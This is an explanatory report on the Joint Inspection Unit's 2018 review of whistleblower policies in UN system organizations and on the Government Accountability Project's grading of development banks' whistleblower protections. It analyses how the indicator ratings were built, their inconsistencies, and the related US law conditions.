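# The Joint Inspection Unit and outside reviews of whistleblower policies in the UN system and development banks

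## What did the reviews examine, and how do UN complaint systems work?

A whistleblower policy sets out how an organization takes in reports of misconduct and how it protects the people who make them. The United Nations system has many such policies because the Secretariat in New York, funds such as UNICEF, and specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization hire their own staff and write many of their own rules. In 2018 the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), the UN system's external oversight body, compared whistleblower policies across 28 organizations. Its report, *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018), rated 23 written policies and found that none passed every test. Outside the UN, civil-society groups have since 2004 graded the multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank, which several states own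 together and which finance development.

### Why the organizations need rules of their own

UN employees who lose their jobs for reporting fraud generally cannot go to court, as employees of a company or a national ministry often can. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations shields the organization from legal process in its member states unless it waives that immunity. Specialized agencies and development banks have comparable, if sometimes narrower, protection under other agreements. Immunity is meant to stop any one government from using its courts to steer an international body, but it also means that staff in a dispute with the UN mostly cannot rely on domestic whistleblower laws. Cronin and Afifi count at least 60 member states with some form of whistleblower protection in domestic law, though this figure comes from a 2007 survey and is probably too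 low by now.

That leaves the organization's internal rules and the administrative tribunals, which are courts that international organizations set up or join to settle employment disputes with their staff. The UN Secretariat and many funds and programmes use the UN Dispute Tribunal, whose rulings can be appealed to the UN Appeals Tribunal. Many specialized agencies use the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO). A tribunal can decide whether a dismissal was lawful, but it does not investigate the fraud that the dismissed person reported. It also judges the employer largely by the employer's own rules, so a gap in the written policy can easily leave staff unprotected. Any new international body with immunity would face the same problem, including the inspectorates that some people propose to check compliance with an AI agreement.

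### Who handles a complaint

Each organization has an executive head, who may be called secretary-general, director-general or executive director and who answers to an assembly or board of member states. Below the executive head, an oversight office audits the organization and investigates misconduct, while an ethics office advises staff on conduct and usually receives complaints of retaliation. An ombudsman offers confidential, informal help with workplace conflicts and stays out of formal proceedings. Human resources and legal offices advise the executive head on sanctions. These two offices work inside the chain of command and are not expected to be independent.

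At the end of 2017, seven of the 28 organizations had no ombudsman, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no ethics office, though it had created one by June 2018. The Universal Postal Union bought its ethics and investigation services from private firms and its ombudsman services from the Swiss postal service.

Definitions also vary from one organization to the next. Cronin and Afifi reduced them to their common elements:

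- Whistleblowing is the disclosure of misconduct in the context of a working relationship.
- A protected activity is a report of misconduct to an approved channel, or cooperation with an authorized audit or investigation.
- Retaliation is any direct or indirect harm that someone recommends, threatens or carries out against a person in connection with a protected activity.

The person reporting must act in good faith, but the allegation need not prove true. Protection also depends on the channel, so someone who goes straight to a newspaper may have none unless the policy provides for outside reporting. The definitions also exclude a person who only argues against a decision, because disagreement discloses no misconduct. The inspectors studied the cases of 17 current and former UN-system personnel who had reported misconduct or retaliation. Nearly a quarter of the cases were, or had begun as,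 disputes of this kind over policy or procedure, and the personnel in those cases all described severe retaliation.

### A misconduct report

In most reports of misconduct, an employee tells a supervisor, who deals with it, and the report is not seen as whistleblowing. According to the inspectors, a report tends to be called whistleblowing when it concerns someone senior, or when it would embarrass management or damage the organization's reputation.

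In a hypothetical case, a procurement officer at a UN agency notices that a director has steered a contract for water pumps to a company that the director's brother owns. The officer's supervisor works for the director, so the officer reports it to the oversight office instead.

Investigators there begin with a preliminary assessment. They secure basic evidence, perhaps the bids and the emails about them, and judge whether the allegation justifies a full investigation. If it does, they establish the facts and write a report. The report goes to the executive head, usually through the human resources and legal offices, whose staff recommend what to do. Some organizations add a disciplinary committee with members from both staff and management. The executive head, or a delegate, then decides. If the director is dismissed, the director can appeal, and the case may reach a tribunal.

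The officer has little say in any of this and may not learn the result. The UN Secretariat's misconduct policy, for example, had no provision for telling the person who reported a case how it ended.

The route a report takes also depends on the employer and the subject. In 2018 the International Maritime Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union sent misconduct reports primarily to human resources, and two other organizations sent them to the ethics office. If the officer had complained of harassment at the UN Development Programme, that report would also have gone to human resources. Cronin and Afifi could not tell whether such offices followed the same two steps of screening and investigation.

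### A retaliation complaint

Suppose the investigation is still open at the end of the year and the director is still in post. The director gives the officer a poor appraisal and recommends against renewing the officer's contract. The officer can then open a second case, regardless of the outcome of the first.

The ethics office handled retaliation complaints in every organization except the IAEA and the Food and Agriculture Organization. It first carries out a prima facie review to decide whether a complaint deserves an investigation, normally using only the information it has received. It considers whether the complainant engaged in a protected activity, whether something harmful followed, and whether there is reason to connect the two.

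The 2018 review gives two standards for how strong that connection must be. Its summary requires enough evidence to support a reasonable belief that retaliation occurred. Its list of definitions is stricter, requiring that the link between the report and the harm be "more likely than not". That is a demanding standard for a first screening, close to what a civil court would require for a final judgment. A case with a suspicious sequence of dates but no incriminating email might meet the first standard and not the second.

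If the complaint passes, investigators take over, and most policies then require the organization to show that it would have let the contract lapse anyway. The executive head makes the final decision on what to do for the officer and whether to discipline the director. The officer can usually challenge that decision before an internal appeals board and then a tribunal.

If the complaint failed the screening, it generally went no further, because many organizations had no outside body to review the ethics office's conclusion. The officer could still contest the loss of the contract, but as an ordinary employment dispute.

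The executive head therefore makes the final decision in both cases. That may do no harm in this example, since the executive head outranks the director and may want a corrupt director removed. The arrangement is much weaker when the accused is the executive head.

### The outside reviewers

The main civil-society group that grades the development banks is the Government Accountability Project (GAP), a US nonprofit law firm that represents whistleblowers. It compares the banks' written policies with its own checklists. GAP is an advocate with a settled view of what whistleblowers need, and it has no official access to the banks' files. Like UN organizations, the banks have immunity, run their own ethics and investigation offices, and rely on administrative tribunals for staff disputes. None of them belongs to the JIU, although its inspectors interviewed World Bank staff in 2018 to learn how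 others handle such cases.

The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) is an official body and is older than most of the policies it reviewed. Its *Mandate* traces the idea for the unit to the UN's financial crisis in the early 1960s. The General Assembly created the unit as an experiment in 1966 and adopted a permanent statute ten years later.

Under the Joint Inspection Unit's statute, the General Assembly appoints up to eleven inspectors, no two from the same country, for five years with one possible renewal. They may not work for a participating organization during their term or for three years afterwards. An inspector can be removed only if all the others agree and the Assembly confirms it. Inspectors can demand any document relevant to their work and make unannounced visits. They publish recommendations but cannot make decisions. Executive heads pass the recommendations to the member states with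 comments, and are obliged to carry one out only once the governing body has approved it.

Critics call this toothless. Conrod Hunte, the JIU's chair, answered them in an interview with Capello, Hermie and Chowdhury (2026) for the magazine UN Today. The setting was friendly, as Chowdhury had worked on the 2018 review. Hunte argues that the General Assembly never meant the unit to enforce anything, and that its influence comes from the quality of its analysis and member states' willingness to use it. He also points to rising acceptance rates.

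The figures partly support him. The annual report of the Joint Inspection Unit (2026) shows that participating organizations accepted 78.8 percent of the recommendations issued from 2017 to 2024, on all subjects, and carried out 81.2 percent of those, or 64 percent of the total. But the organizations supply these numbers themselves, and the JIU did not schedule a regular review to verify a sample of them until 2026. Executive heads also do not always comment on reports and distribute them in time. The UN General Assembly had to repeat its request that they do so in *Joint Inspection Unit* (2026), a resolution of April that year.

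The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) remains small, with eleven inspectors and 21 secretariat staff for 28 organizations. A 29th, the International Organization for Migration, joins in January 2027. The organizations share the unit's cost, and the World Food Programme paid 22 percent of it in 2025. Whistleblowers cannot get a ruling from the JIU, which reads its statute as excluding individual misconduct cases that have no bearing on efficiency or the use of funds. It had received 18 allegations of misconduct since 2015, and it usually refers them to other bodies or tells the complainant where to take them.

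### Why the JIU took up whistleblowing

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, proposed the 2018 review and was one of the organizations it covered. Several UN whistleblowers had gone public in the preceding years, some because they thought their organizations had ignored them and some because they feared retaliation. Devex's *UN's lack of protection for whistleblowers* reported that by the time the review appeared, the UN was also dealing with a series of allegations against high-ranking officials, and several agencies were already changing how staff could report abuse.

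Cronin and Afifi found that, more often than not, organizations wrote their policies after an embarrassing case or because member states asked for them. The UN Secretariat issued its first policy against retaliation in 2005, after allegations of sexual exploitation by peacekeepers and a scandal over the oil-for-food programme, which had let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for humanitarian goods. It revised that policy because it lost *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General* (2012), in which the Dispute Tribunal stressed that a promise of protection needs effective enforcement. Other organizations' policies had their own histories, and the inspectors blamed this piecemeal drafting for the differences they found in who had protection, which acts counted and where people could report.

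The Joint Inspection Unit's review, conducted from May 2017 to May 2018, was the first to compare whistleblower policies across the whole UN system. It covered 28 organizations but only 23 policies, because five of the organizations used the Secretariat's. The inspectors rated each policy against 22 indicators, interviewed 408 people and ran a staff survey that drew 15,862 responses.

The inspectors also relied on the 17 personnel cases, which call for more caution as evidence. Some people responded to an invitation that ethics offices passed on to those they had advised, and others came forward on their own, so the group is not a representative sample. To protect the people involved, the inspectors did not check their accounts with the organizations concerned. They used the cases to look for gaps in policies and procedures, not to judge who had been right.

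## How did the Joint Inspection Unit rate the policies?

The ratings of the written policies are stronger evidence than the personnel cases. Cronin and Afifi judged every policy in force on 31 December 2017 by the same criteria, let the organizations contest their ratings, and published the results. The ratings cover only the written rules, though, and not whether organizations followed them.

### How the inspectors built the tests

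The JIU hired the Transnational Research Institute on Corruption at the Australian National University to do the groundwork. A whistleblowing policy expert on the institute's staff analysed 27 source documents, including a 2012 US whistleblower law, a Council of Europe recommendation, a model law from the Organization of American States, and guidance from the UK's National Audit Office and the anti-corruption group Transparency International.

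Eight of the 27 were British, and most dealt with national laws, companies or public bodies within one country. Few dealt with international organizations. The list also included proposals from the UN's own staff unions and a checklist that Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project (GAP) published in 2016. The JIU's tests and GAP's therefore share some assumptions, so when a policy scores poorly on both for the same gap, the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the tests had been developed independently.

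The expert drew seven draft criteria from these documents: reporting options, tracking and investigation, risk assessment, support for staff, protection against retaliation, staff training, and the general strength of the policy. The inspectors tested them informally with specialists from outside the UN system, to avoid a conflict of interest, and then cut the list to five. They wanted criteria that someone could apply to a written policy alone, so they dropped training and risk assessment, although they recommended both elsewhere in the review.

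The five final criteria contain 22 indicators: six on reporting misconduct (criterion 1), four on protection against retaliation (criterion 2), three on support for people who report (criterion 3), four on the review, recording and investigation of reports (criterion 4), and five on the general clarity of the policy (criterion 5). Each policy got one of three marks on each indicator: fully addressed, partly addressed or not addressed. That makes 506 marks for the 23 policies, and the table shows the counts.

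| Indicator | What the policy had to do | Fully | Partly | Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Offer at least two internal channels for reporting misconduct | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | Allow reports to an independent oversight body | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.3 | Allow both confidential and anonymous reporting | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| 1.4 | Have specific provisions for reports about the executive head and the head of oversight | 3 | 9 | 11 |
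| 1.5 | Allow reports in any of the organization's working languages | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.6 | Explain when and how to report to an outside body, such as the police or the media | 17 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.1 | Provide a way to complain of retaliation | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | Provide protective measures, such as a transfer or a new supervisor | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.3 | Require feedback on the outcome of both misconduct and retaliation reports | 11 | 12 | 0 |
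| 2.4 | Make people who retaliate subject to discipline | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.1 | Set out when and how senior management helps to protect the person | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.2 | Point to informal advice, such as an ombudsman or a staff union | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| 3.3 | Provide an external, independent appeal if a retaliation complaint fails its prima facie review or protection is inadequate | 7 | 0 | 16 |
| 4.1 | Require a first review and then, if justified, a detailed investigation | 17 | 4 | 2 |
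| 4.2 | Require a record of every report, even if nothing further happens | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 4.3 | Set time frames for reviews and investigations | 2 | 21 | 0 |
| 4.4 | Provide a way to refer investigations outside or seek outside advice | 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 5.1 | Define clearly which people and activities it covers | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.2 | Include a duty to report, tied to the code of conduct | 23 | 0 | 0 |
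| 5.3 | Be a single document that is easy to find on the public website | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 5.4 | Use plain language and examples, and exist in all working languages | 2 | 21 | 0 |
| 5.5 | Provide for its own periodic review and updating | 1 | 3 | 19 |

### The results

The inspectors gave full marks in 295 of 506 ratings (58.3 percent) and partial marks in 121. In the other 90, they found that the policy did not address the indicator at all. Four indicators (2.1, 3.1, 5.1 and 5.2) raise the overall percentage without distinguishing good policies from bad ones, because every policy fully met them. They account for 92 of the full marks. On the other 18 indicators, 49 percent of the ratings were full marks.

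No policy fully met all 22 indicators. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) came closest with 19, and the median policy fully met 14. WIPO fully met every indicator under the first four criteria and fell short only on clarity. No organization fully met every clarity indicator, because only the World Health Organization (WHO) fully met indicator 5.3 and only the UN Secretariat fully met 5.5. The lack of a perfect score is a poor measure of how well the best policies protected people.

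The result also does not distinguish a weak provision from a missing one. The UN Development Programme's policy fell short on eight indicators and the UN Population Fund's on seven, but neither was rated "not addressed" on any indicator, while WIPO's policy received that rating on one.

Neither an organization's size nor its policy's age explains the scores very well. The World Meteorological Organization, with about 320 employees, had 15 full marks, one more than the Secretariat, with nearly 39,000. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestine refugees, had the oldest policy in the sample, from December 2007. It received 16 full marks, partly because the inspectors also considered newer documents. The Universal Postal Union, which revised its policy in November 2017, weeks before the cut-off, had ten.

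Cronin and Afifi singled out nine indicators for urgent correction. Three concern clarity (5.3 to 5.5), and the others cover reports about leaders, informal advice, appeals, record-keeping, time frames and outside investigation. They said that no more than a third of the policies fully met any of the nine, but in their own table this is true of only seven. Eight policies (35 percent) fully met the indicator on record-keeping, and nine (39 percent) fully met the one on informal advice.

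### Three policies compared

The inspectors did not rank the organizations or publish a total for each. Anyone can add up the marks in their master table, but the lowest totals show why a ranking would be fragile.

| Organization | Fully | Partly | Not | Score if a partial mark counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | 19 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 7 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
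| International Labour Organization (ILO) | 6 | 10 | 6 | 11 |

If only full marks count, the ILO has the worst policy of the 23 and the ITU the second worst. If a partial mark counts half, the ILO gets 6 + (10 × ½) = 11 and the ITU 7 + (6 × ½) = 10, so they change places. The inspectors never gave partial marks a value, but the ITU ranks below the ILO whenever one is worth more than a quarter of a full mark. WIPO ranks first under either method, and the runner-up at half credit is the UN Population Fund, with 18.5.

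The ILO and the ITU fell short in different ways. The ILO had several reporting channels, but the type of misconduct determined which one staff could use. They had to report fraud to the director-general, through the treasurer and the chief internal auditor, and take formal complaints of harassment to human resources. The inspectors gave this arrangement a partial mark on indicator 1.1. The ITU offered no second internal channel and got no marks on that indicator. It did better than the ILO on protection because its policy set out several measures for a person who suffered retaliation, while the ILO's policy got only a partial mark. A total score does not show which policy would suit a particular member of staff. Someone who feared losing their job might reasonably prefer the ITU's rules, while someone who did not trust the designated recipient might prefer the ILO's.

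### Could people find and understand the rules?

Apart from the count for time frames, the three lowest counts of full marks were all under criterion 5, which covers the basics of a usable policy. Fourteen organizations did not put their policy against retaliation on their public websites. Some published that policy but kept related documents, such as investigation guidelines, on an internal network or within one office. At the Food and Agriculture Organization, the rules on telling people what had happened to their reports were in a case manual for investigators, which other staff could not consult.

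Unpublished policies are a particular problem for suppliers and aid recipients, who may see fraud but cannot access the organization's intranet. In the JIU's survey, consultants, interns and other workers without staff status were the least familiar with the policies, and the inspectors thought this was partly because some policies were not published. Outside researchers also cannot check the JIU's ratings against a policy they cannot read.

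Even people with access to the policies often had to consult more than one document to find all the rules. Only WHO, the World Tourism Organization and UNAIDS (the joint UN programme on HIV/AIDS) had all the relevant provisions in a single document, and only WHO made that document easy for the public to find. Sixteen organizations split the provisions between two documents, usually because the ethics office was responsible for the policy on retaliation and the oversight office for the one on misconduct. Three organizations used three or more.

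The policies were also often hard to read. The UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression found the Secretariat's policy "clouded somewhat by its legalism", and experts told the inspectors that lawyers seemed to have written some policies for other lawyers. Only WHO and UNAIDS gave examples of when the rules applied, and only they had versions in all six official UN languages. Eight organizations had a policy only in English. The organizations objected that translating a whole body of policy is expensive and needs native speakers who also know the subject. They wanted to give priority to working languages, which is all that indicator 5.4 requires. The inspectors nevertheless urged organizations with a large field presence to go further.

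The Secretariat's revised policy of November 2017 required the Secretary-General to review it every year. The UN Development Programme had promised a single review, two years after adopting its policy, and got a partial mark for updating. The World Tourism Organization replied that it had never needed to review its policy because it was so small and had so few retaliation cases.

All 23 policies got full marks for defining whom and what they covered (5.1), but this criterion tests for clear wording, so a policy can pass while covering very little. WIPO, the ILO and the World Tourism Organization protected only their staff. WHO and UNAIDS protected people only if they reported misconduct that posed a significant risk to the organization as a whole. Cronin and Afifi wanted policies to cover all staff, other personnel and outside suppliers, but only three of the 23 protected suppliers.

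### How the organizations contested their marks

The JIU sent each organization its draft ratings in November 2017 and invited it to challenge any of them with documents. All 23 replied in detail by December. They could challenge the ratings again in May 2018, when the JIU circulated the full draft of the review for comment. The inspectors and their expert changed 175 of the 506 ratings (34.6 percent), raising 155 and lowering 20.

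That is a lot of changes for a review of written policies, partly because the inspectors changed which documents they counted. They had planned to rate only each organization's anti-retaliation policy. During the review they decided to include other documents, such as investigation guidelines, oversight charters and disciplinary rules, because most organizations dealt with misconduct and retaliation under separate policies. This was fairer to the organizations, but it meant the ratings measured whether the necessary rules existed anywhere, rather than whether one policy contained them. The inspectors penalized organizations for scattering rules across documents only under indicator 5.3.

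The process probably made the final marks slightly too high. Organizations had reason to challenge marks that were too low but not marks that were too high, so mistakes in their favour were more likely to survive. The 20 reductions show that the inspectors did look for such mistakes too. Cronin and Afifi do not say how many of the 155 increases resulted in full marks. If all of them did, they account for more than half of the final 295 full marks.

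When the inspectors refused to change a mark, they gave the reason in a note. Many of these disputes were about whether an unwritten practice should count. The Secretariat, for instance, objected to its mark for record-keeping (4.2) because its ethics office kept a database of every retaliation complaint, including those it did not pursue and the reasons why. The inspectors left the mark at "not addressed" because no written rule required the database. The Secretariat had a point, since a complainant benefits from a record whether or not a rule requires it, but a new head of office can drop an unwritten practice, and a complainant cannot easily hold the organization to it before a tribunal.

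Other disputes were about whether a provision was strong enough to count. The Universal Postal Union had misconduct reports sent to Ernst & Young, a private audit firm. The inspectors still marked indicator 1.2, which calls for an independent channel, "not addressed", because the firm could not open an investigation without the director-general's approval.

The organizations also complained together, through the Chief Executives Board, on which the heads of UN bodies sit. Most of them called the JIU's best practices "arguable benchmarks" and thought that some ratings misjudged their rules. They added that standards from national governments and companies might not suit every international organization. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2019) replied in a letter that the organizations had had two opportunities to comment on the criteria and correct the marks. This answers the charge of factual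 error fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about the benchmarks, which the inspectors had settled before they sent out any ratings. However, the organizations did not name, in their comments on the ratings, any indicator that they thought an international body should not have to meet.

### How reliable are the marks?

The inspectors did not apply their rule about written text consistently. None of the policies specified the languages in which people could report. Cronin and Afifi still gave 22 of them full marks on indicator 1.5, because oversight and ethics offices confirmed that they accepted reports in any working language. The Secretariat gave the same kind of assurance about record-keeping but got no credit for it. Without those 22 full marks on indicator 1.5, the overall share of full marks drops from 58.3 to 54 percent.

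The inspectors also varied in how they treated supporting documents. UNRWA got a full mark for reports about leaders (1.4), partly because of its investigation policy. The same policy had to be reviewed every three years under its own terms, but UNRWA got "not addressed" for periodic review (5.5). The inspectors may have reasoned that an investigation policy covers only half of the subject, though a partial mark would then seem more natural.

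The marks for WHO and UNAIDS give some indication of how consistent the ratings were, because UNAIDS used WHO's policy, together with an information note of its own. The two got the same mark on 20 of the 22 indicators, which is reassuring. One difference is easy to explain, because WHO published the policy and UNAIDS did not. The other is harder to justify, because WHO received a partial mark for record-keeping and UNAIDS received none, although the inspectors wrote that neither had a written provision. Only the WHO and UNAIDS policies fully met indicator 5.4, and they were essentially one text.

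Some marks do not match the inspectors' own account. They wrote that the Universal Postal Union had no provision for referring misconduct or retaliation investigations outside the organization, but gave it full marks on that point (4.4). Perhaps they gave it credit for hiring a private firm to do its investigations, but they did not explain the mark.

WIPO spotted another error. In the body of the review, Cronin and Afifi named two organizations that met every indicator under criterion 1, UNRWA and the UN refugee agency (UNHCR). In the summary they counted three, and their table shows that the third was WIPO. They also left WIPO out of the body under criterion 3, where they listed three organizations instead of the four in the summary and table. On informal advice, the text has seven policies fully meeting the indicator, but the table has nine. WIPO and UNAIDS both received full marks on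 that indicator after contesting their ratings or sending in more information. If the inspectors raised those two marks and forgot to update the text, that would account for the difference exactly. The table is therefore probably more reliable where it differs from the text.

None of these errors is large enough to overturn the main findings. Only three policies had proper rules for reports about both the executive head and the head of oversight, and correcting a few marks elsewhere would not change that. But a difference of one or two marks between organizations means very little.

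The design of the indicators matters more than the slips. Many indicators combine several requirements, and a policy got full marks only if it met them all. Twelve policies got partial marks on feedback (2.3), eight of them because they promised to tell people the outcome of a retaliation complaint but not of a misconduct report. Nearly every organization had deadlines for retaliation complaints, but 21 missed full marks on time frames, mostly because they lacked deadlines for misconduct reports. So even where few policies got full marks, most may have had some of what the inspectors wanted.

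A partial mark can also reflect missing paperwork. For 14 organizations, the inspectors could not confirm the time frames for misconduct cases from the documents they received. Each organization may have had no deadlines, or may have failed to send the manual that set them.

The overall percentage gives every indicator the same weight. A policy loses as much for lacking examples as for lacking a safe way to report misconduct by the executive head. Five of the 22 indicators concern clarity and three concern support, so clarity counts for more than support in the total, though the inspectors never argued that it should. Each policy also counts once, whether it covers the Universal Postal Union's 312 employees or the Secretariat and five other organizations.

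The ratings omit some important safeguards. Cronin and Afifi assessed the independence of ethics and oversight offices in a separate chapter, so a policy could rate well even if the people who applied it had little protection from the executive head. No indicator covers the reversed burden of proof, under which the organization must show that it would have acted the same way if the person had not reported misconduct. Seventeen of the 23 policies had this rule. Officials in some organizations told the inspectors that it was there only because someone had copied it from another policy, and that the organization disregarded it.

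## How did civil-society groups grade the development banks?

The Government Accountability Project (GAP) graded the development banks with checklists that mostly test whether a whistleblower could win a case under a bank's own rules. One of its main criteria was the burden-of-proof rule that the JIU left out of its ratings. GAP published its first scores in 2004, fourteen years before the JIU's review.

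### The 2004 scores

The Ford Foundation, a US charity, funded the research. GAP's staff and a group of law students gathered what they could find on whistleblower policy and practice at the World Bank and three regional banks. They met representatives of each bank at least once, and interviewed whistleblowers, critics of the banks and legislative staff. They then compared each bank with a 24-point checklist, which Tom Devine, GAP's legal director, described in a July 2004 statement for the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 108-734*. The points fell under five headings:

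- whether the policy was comprehensive in scope
- whether someone who suffered retaliation could get an impartial hearing
- whether the bank judged claims by modern legal standards, such as a fair burden of proof
- whether people who won their cases received enough relief
- whether reporting could make a difference to the misconduct itself

GAP marked each of the 24 points pass or fail and also rated it from 0 to 4. The highest possible total is 96, so GAP must have converted the totals to get scores out of 100, but Devine did not explain how. If the scores are simple percentages, the World Bank's 60 means an average rating of 2.4 out of 4.

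| Bank | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| World Bank | 60 |
| Asian Development Bank | 55 (50 in GAP's Senate statement) |
| Inter-American Development Bank | 49 |
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) | 45 |

The Asian bank's score of 55 comes from *Four MDB’s Fail to Protect Whistleblowers, Group Finds* (McIntosh, 2004), a news item published a few days before Devine gave the Senate the lower figure. Using the lower figure cuts the Asian bank's lead over the Inter-American bank from six points to one but doesn't change the order of the banks. GAP failed all four banks, though Devine did not state a pass mark.

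Most of GAP's objections concerned what happened once a dispute began. None of the banks let a whistleblower take a retaliation case to a decision-maker outside the bank. None had a record of reinstating staff, even those who proved that the bank had removed them illegally. The banks protected only internal reports and prohibited staff from taking damaging information even to the police or legislature of a member country. They did better on time limits, giving staff at least 90 days to file a grievance, and the World Bank had the only confidential hotline that GAP thought reliable.

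The scores reflect the written rules more than practice. Devine told a Senate roundtable in October 2004 (*Whistleblower protection policies of multilateral development banks*) that nearly all the new whistleblowers came from the World Bank, which had the highest score. He called the bank's policy "the primary weapon against them". But the World Bank is the largest of the four and, like GAP, has its headquarters in Washington, so its staff were probably the most likely to contact GAP anyway.

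The following April, Devine, Oliviero and Sahaf (2005) told the Senate in *Whistleblower Protection Policies of Regional Development Banks* that they had heard from more than two dozen whistleblowers and that the banks' practices were far worse than their policies. This evidence has a similar weakness, because people whose complaints a bank handles well have little reason to contact an advocacy group.

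### From a checklist to a published standard

In December 2006 GAP published a general standard for international organizations, *International Best Practices for Whistleblower Policies at Intergovernmental Organizations* (Devine 2006). It has 20 requirements under much the same five headings as the checklist: nine on coverage, three on the hearing, two on the legal tests, five on relief, and one on whether a report leads to corrective action.

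Devine listed precedents for nearly every requirement, including some from banks to which GAP had given failing grades two years earlier. For example, he cited the EBRD's grievance rules on paying a winner's legal fees and the World Bank's investigations manual on the burden of proof. The exception was a proposal that organizations waive their immunity from national courts if they offer no independent way to settle disputes. He could cite only American and French courts that had overridden immunity in some cases. The precedents suggest that most of the requirements are workable individually, but they don't show that any organization had adopted all of them.

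Under the burden-of-proof requirement, the procurement officer in the earlier example would first have to show that the report probably contributed to the loss of the contract. The organization would then need "clear and convincing" evidence for its own explanation, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

Devine wrote that after the US government adopted this test, the share of its whistleblowers who won their cases rose from 1 to 5 percent a year to 25 to 33 percent. He gave no source for these figures. Even if they are right, the test itself may not explain the whole rise, because a more favourable test may also change who decides to bring a case.

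GAP kept revising its standard. *International Best Practices for Whistleblower Policies* (Devine and Walden, 2013) dropped the reference to intergovernmental organizations from its title. Another edition followed in 2016, in time for the JIU's expert to use it as a source.

Some of GAP's requirements also became stricter. In 2004 GAP counted a 90-day limit for filing a grievance as one of the banks' strengths, and in 2006 it called three months the minimum. By 2012 its minimum was six months, and it criticized the Inter-American bank for allowing only 90 days. A bank could therefore be rated lower without changing its rules, so GAP's verdicts from different years are not directly comparable.

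### The four conditions in US law

In November 2005 the US Congress adopted several of GAP's demands as official policy. Section 1505 of Public Law 109-102, which is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, lists what each development bank should do. It requires the Treasury Secretary to have the US representative on each bank's board promote the list. GAP finds four conditions for whistleblower policies in it:

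- The bank follows best practices for legal burdens of proof.
- It protects people who lawfully disclose misconduct in public, as well as those who report it internally.
- It gives them access to independent adjudication, including arbitration outside the bank, with an arbitrator whom both sides choose and pay for.
- It eliminates the effects of proven retaliation, so that a person who wins is no worse off than before.

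The law numbers only three of these conditions. GAP counts public disclosure, which appears in the sentence introducing them, as the fourth. The arbitration condition matters most for organizations with immunity, because an outside arbitrator can settle a dispute without the organization having to submit to a national court.

GAP has overstated how binding the conditions are. Its later reports describe them as prerequisites for US support, and in 2010 it argued that the US representative at the Asian bank could not lawfully support a policy that did not meet them. The section sets out what US representatives should promote, but it does not dictate their votes or stop payments to a bank that falls short. Congress tied some money for the Inter-American bank to similar conditions in a separate law, the Consolidated Appropriations Act for 2012.

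US law is not an independent check on GAP's standard either. In its 2004 statement to the U.S. Senate and again in April 2005, GAP urged the banks to adopt binding arbitration by a mutually chosen arbitrator, the US burden of proof and full relief for people who win. Seven months later, all three were in the law. Devine then cited the law in 2006 as a precedent for the same requirements. So when GAP reports that a bank has failed both GAP's best practices and US law, the result is closer to one finding than two.

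### Reviews of single banks

The World Bank adopted a rewritten whistleblower policy in 2008, followed by the Asian Development Bank in 2009 and the Inter-American Development Bank in 2010. GAP assessed several of the new policies separately, without scoring them.

The Government Accountability Project's (GAP) *Evaluation of the Asian Development Bank's New Whistleblower and Witness Protection Policy* (2010) judged the new policy better in many ways than the old one, but found that it met only one of the four US conditions, the one on public disclosure. Even there, GAP objected to an undefined exception for confidentiality obligations to third parties.

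The policy also protected anyone who reported misconduct "voluntarily", which GAP read as excluding auditors and investigators whose job was to report it. GAP knew of no other international organization with such an exclusion. But it called the protection for outsiders, such as contractors and the people a project was meant to help, "exemplary". It also praised the bank for giving the whistleblower the investigators' report on the retaliation complaint.

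Two years later, the Government Accountability Project's *Review of the Inter-American Development Bank Revised Staff Rule No. Pe-328* (2012) failed the bank's policy on all four conditions. Section 13 of the rule contained the burden of proof that GAP wanted, but the definition of retaliation excluded any action based on the "appropriate application" of the bank's other rules. GAP argued that a manager looking for a pretext could always find such a rule, so the exclusion undermined the burden of proof. The review advised whistleblowers who feared retaliation to avoid the bank's channels altogether.

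GAP's reviewers read the rule differently in a later report on five banks, which listed section 13 among the Inter-American Development Bank's strengths and did not mention the exclusion.

*A Whistleblower's Bill of Rights Through a World Bank Lens* (Henderson, 2016), published by GAP, concluded that the World Bank's protections against retaliation also fell short of the US standard.

### The five-bank assessment

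By then GAP was more concerned with how the banks applied their policies than with how the policies were worded. Beatrice Edwards of GAP, a former World Bank employee, told the news agency Inter Press Service that the policies were in place and the problem was putting them into effect (*Despite Reforms, Whistleblowers at Development Banks Face Retaliation*, 2011). Samantha Feinstein later tried to measure for GAP how well five banks were doing this. Her report is undated, but she must have finished it in 2018 or 2019, because it includes tribunal judgments from 2018 and GAP posted the file in September 2019.

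Feinstein used three measures: the number of cases, the number of decisions (and how many involved whistleblowing), and the details of each case, including the outcome and any relief. She could find little of this information, as the table shows.

| Bank | Where the data came from | What Feinstein found |
|---|---|---|
| African Development Bank | Its published reports; it sent nothing in reply to requests | One whistleblower case reported since 2009 |
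| Asian Development Bank | Unpublished figures that its integrity office supplied | Six retaliation complaints since 2009, none substantiated; one whistleblower case among 18 at its tribunal |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Published tribunal judgments | Two whistleblower cases among 108 judgments, 1998–2018 |
| Islamic Development Bank | None; it did not answer requests over two months | Nothing on results |
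| World Bank | Published tribunal judgments | Eight whistleblower cases among 114 judgments, 2014–2018 |

The African Development Bank is the clearest case of a good written policy with no evidence that it works. Feinstein praised the policy for its wide coverage and strong confidentiality. It required public reports on retaliation cases, but she found none on the bank's website. The integrity department had stopped issuing annual reports after 2014, and its earlier figures included a backlog of investigations but almost nothing about what happened to whistleblowers. She emailed the director repeatedly and made two formal requests for information, without result.

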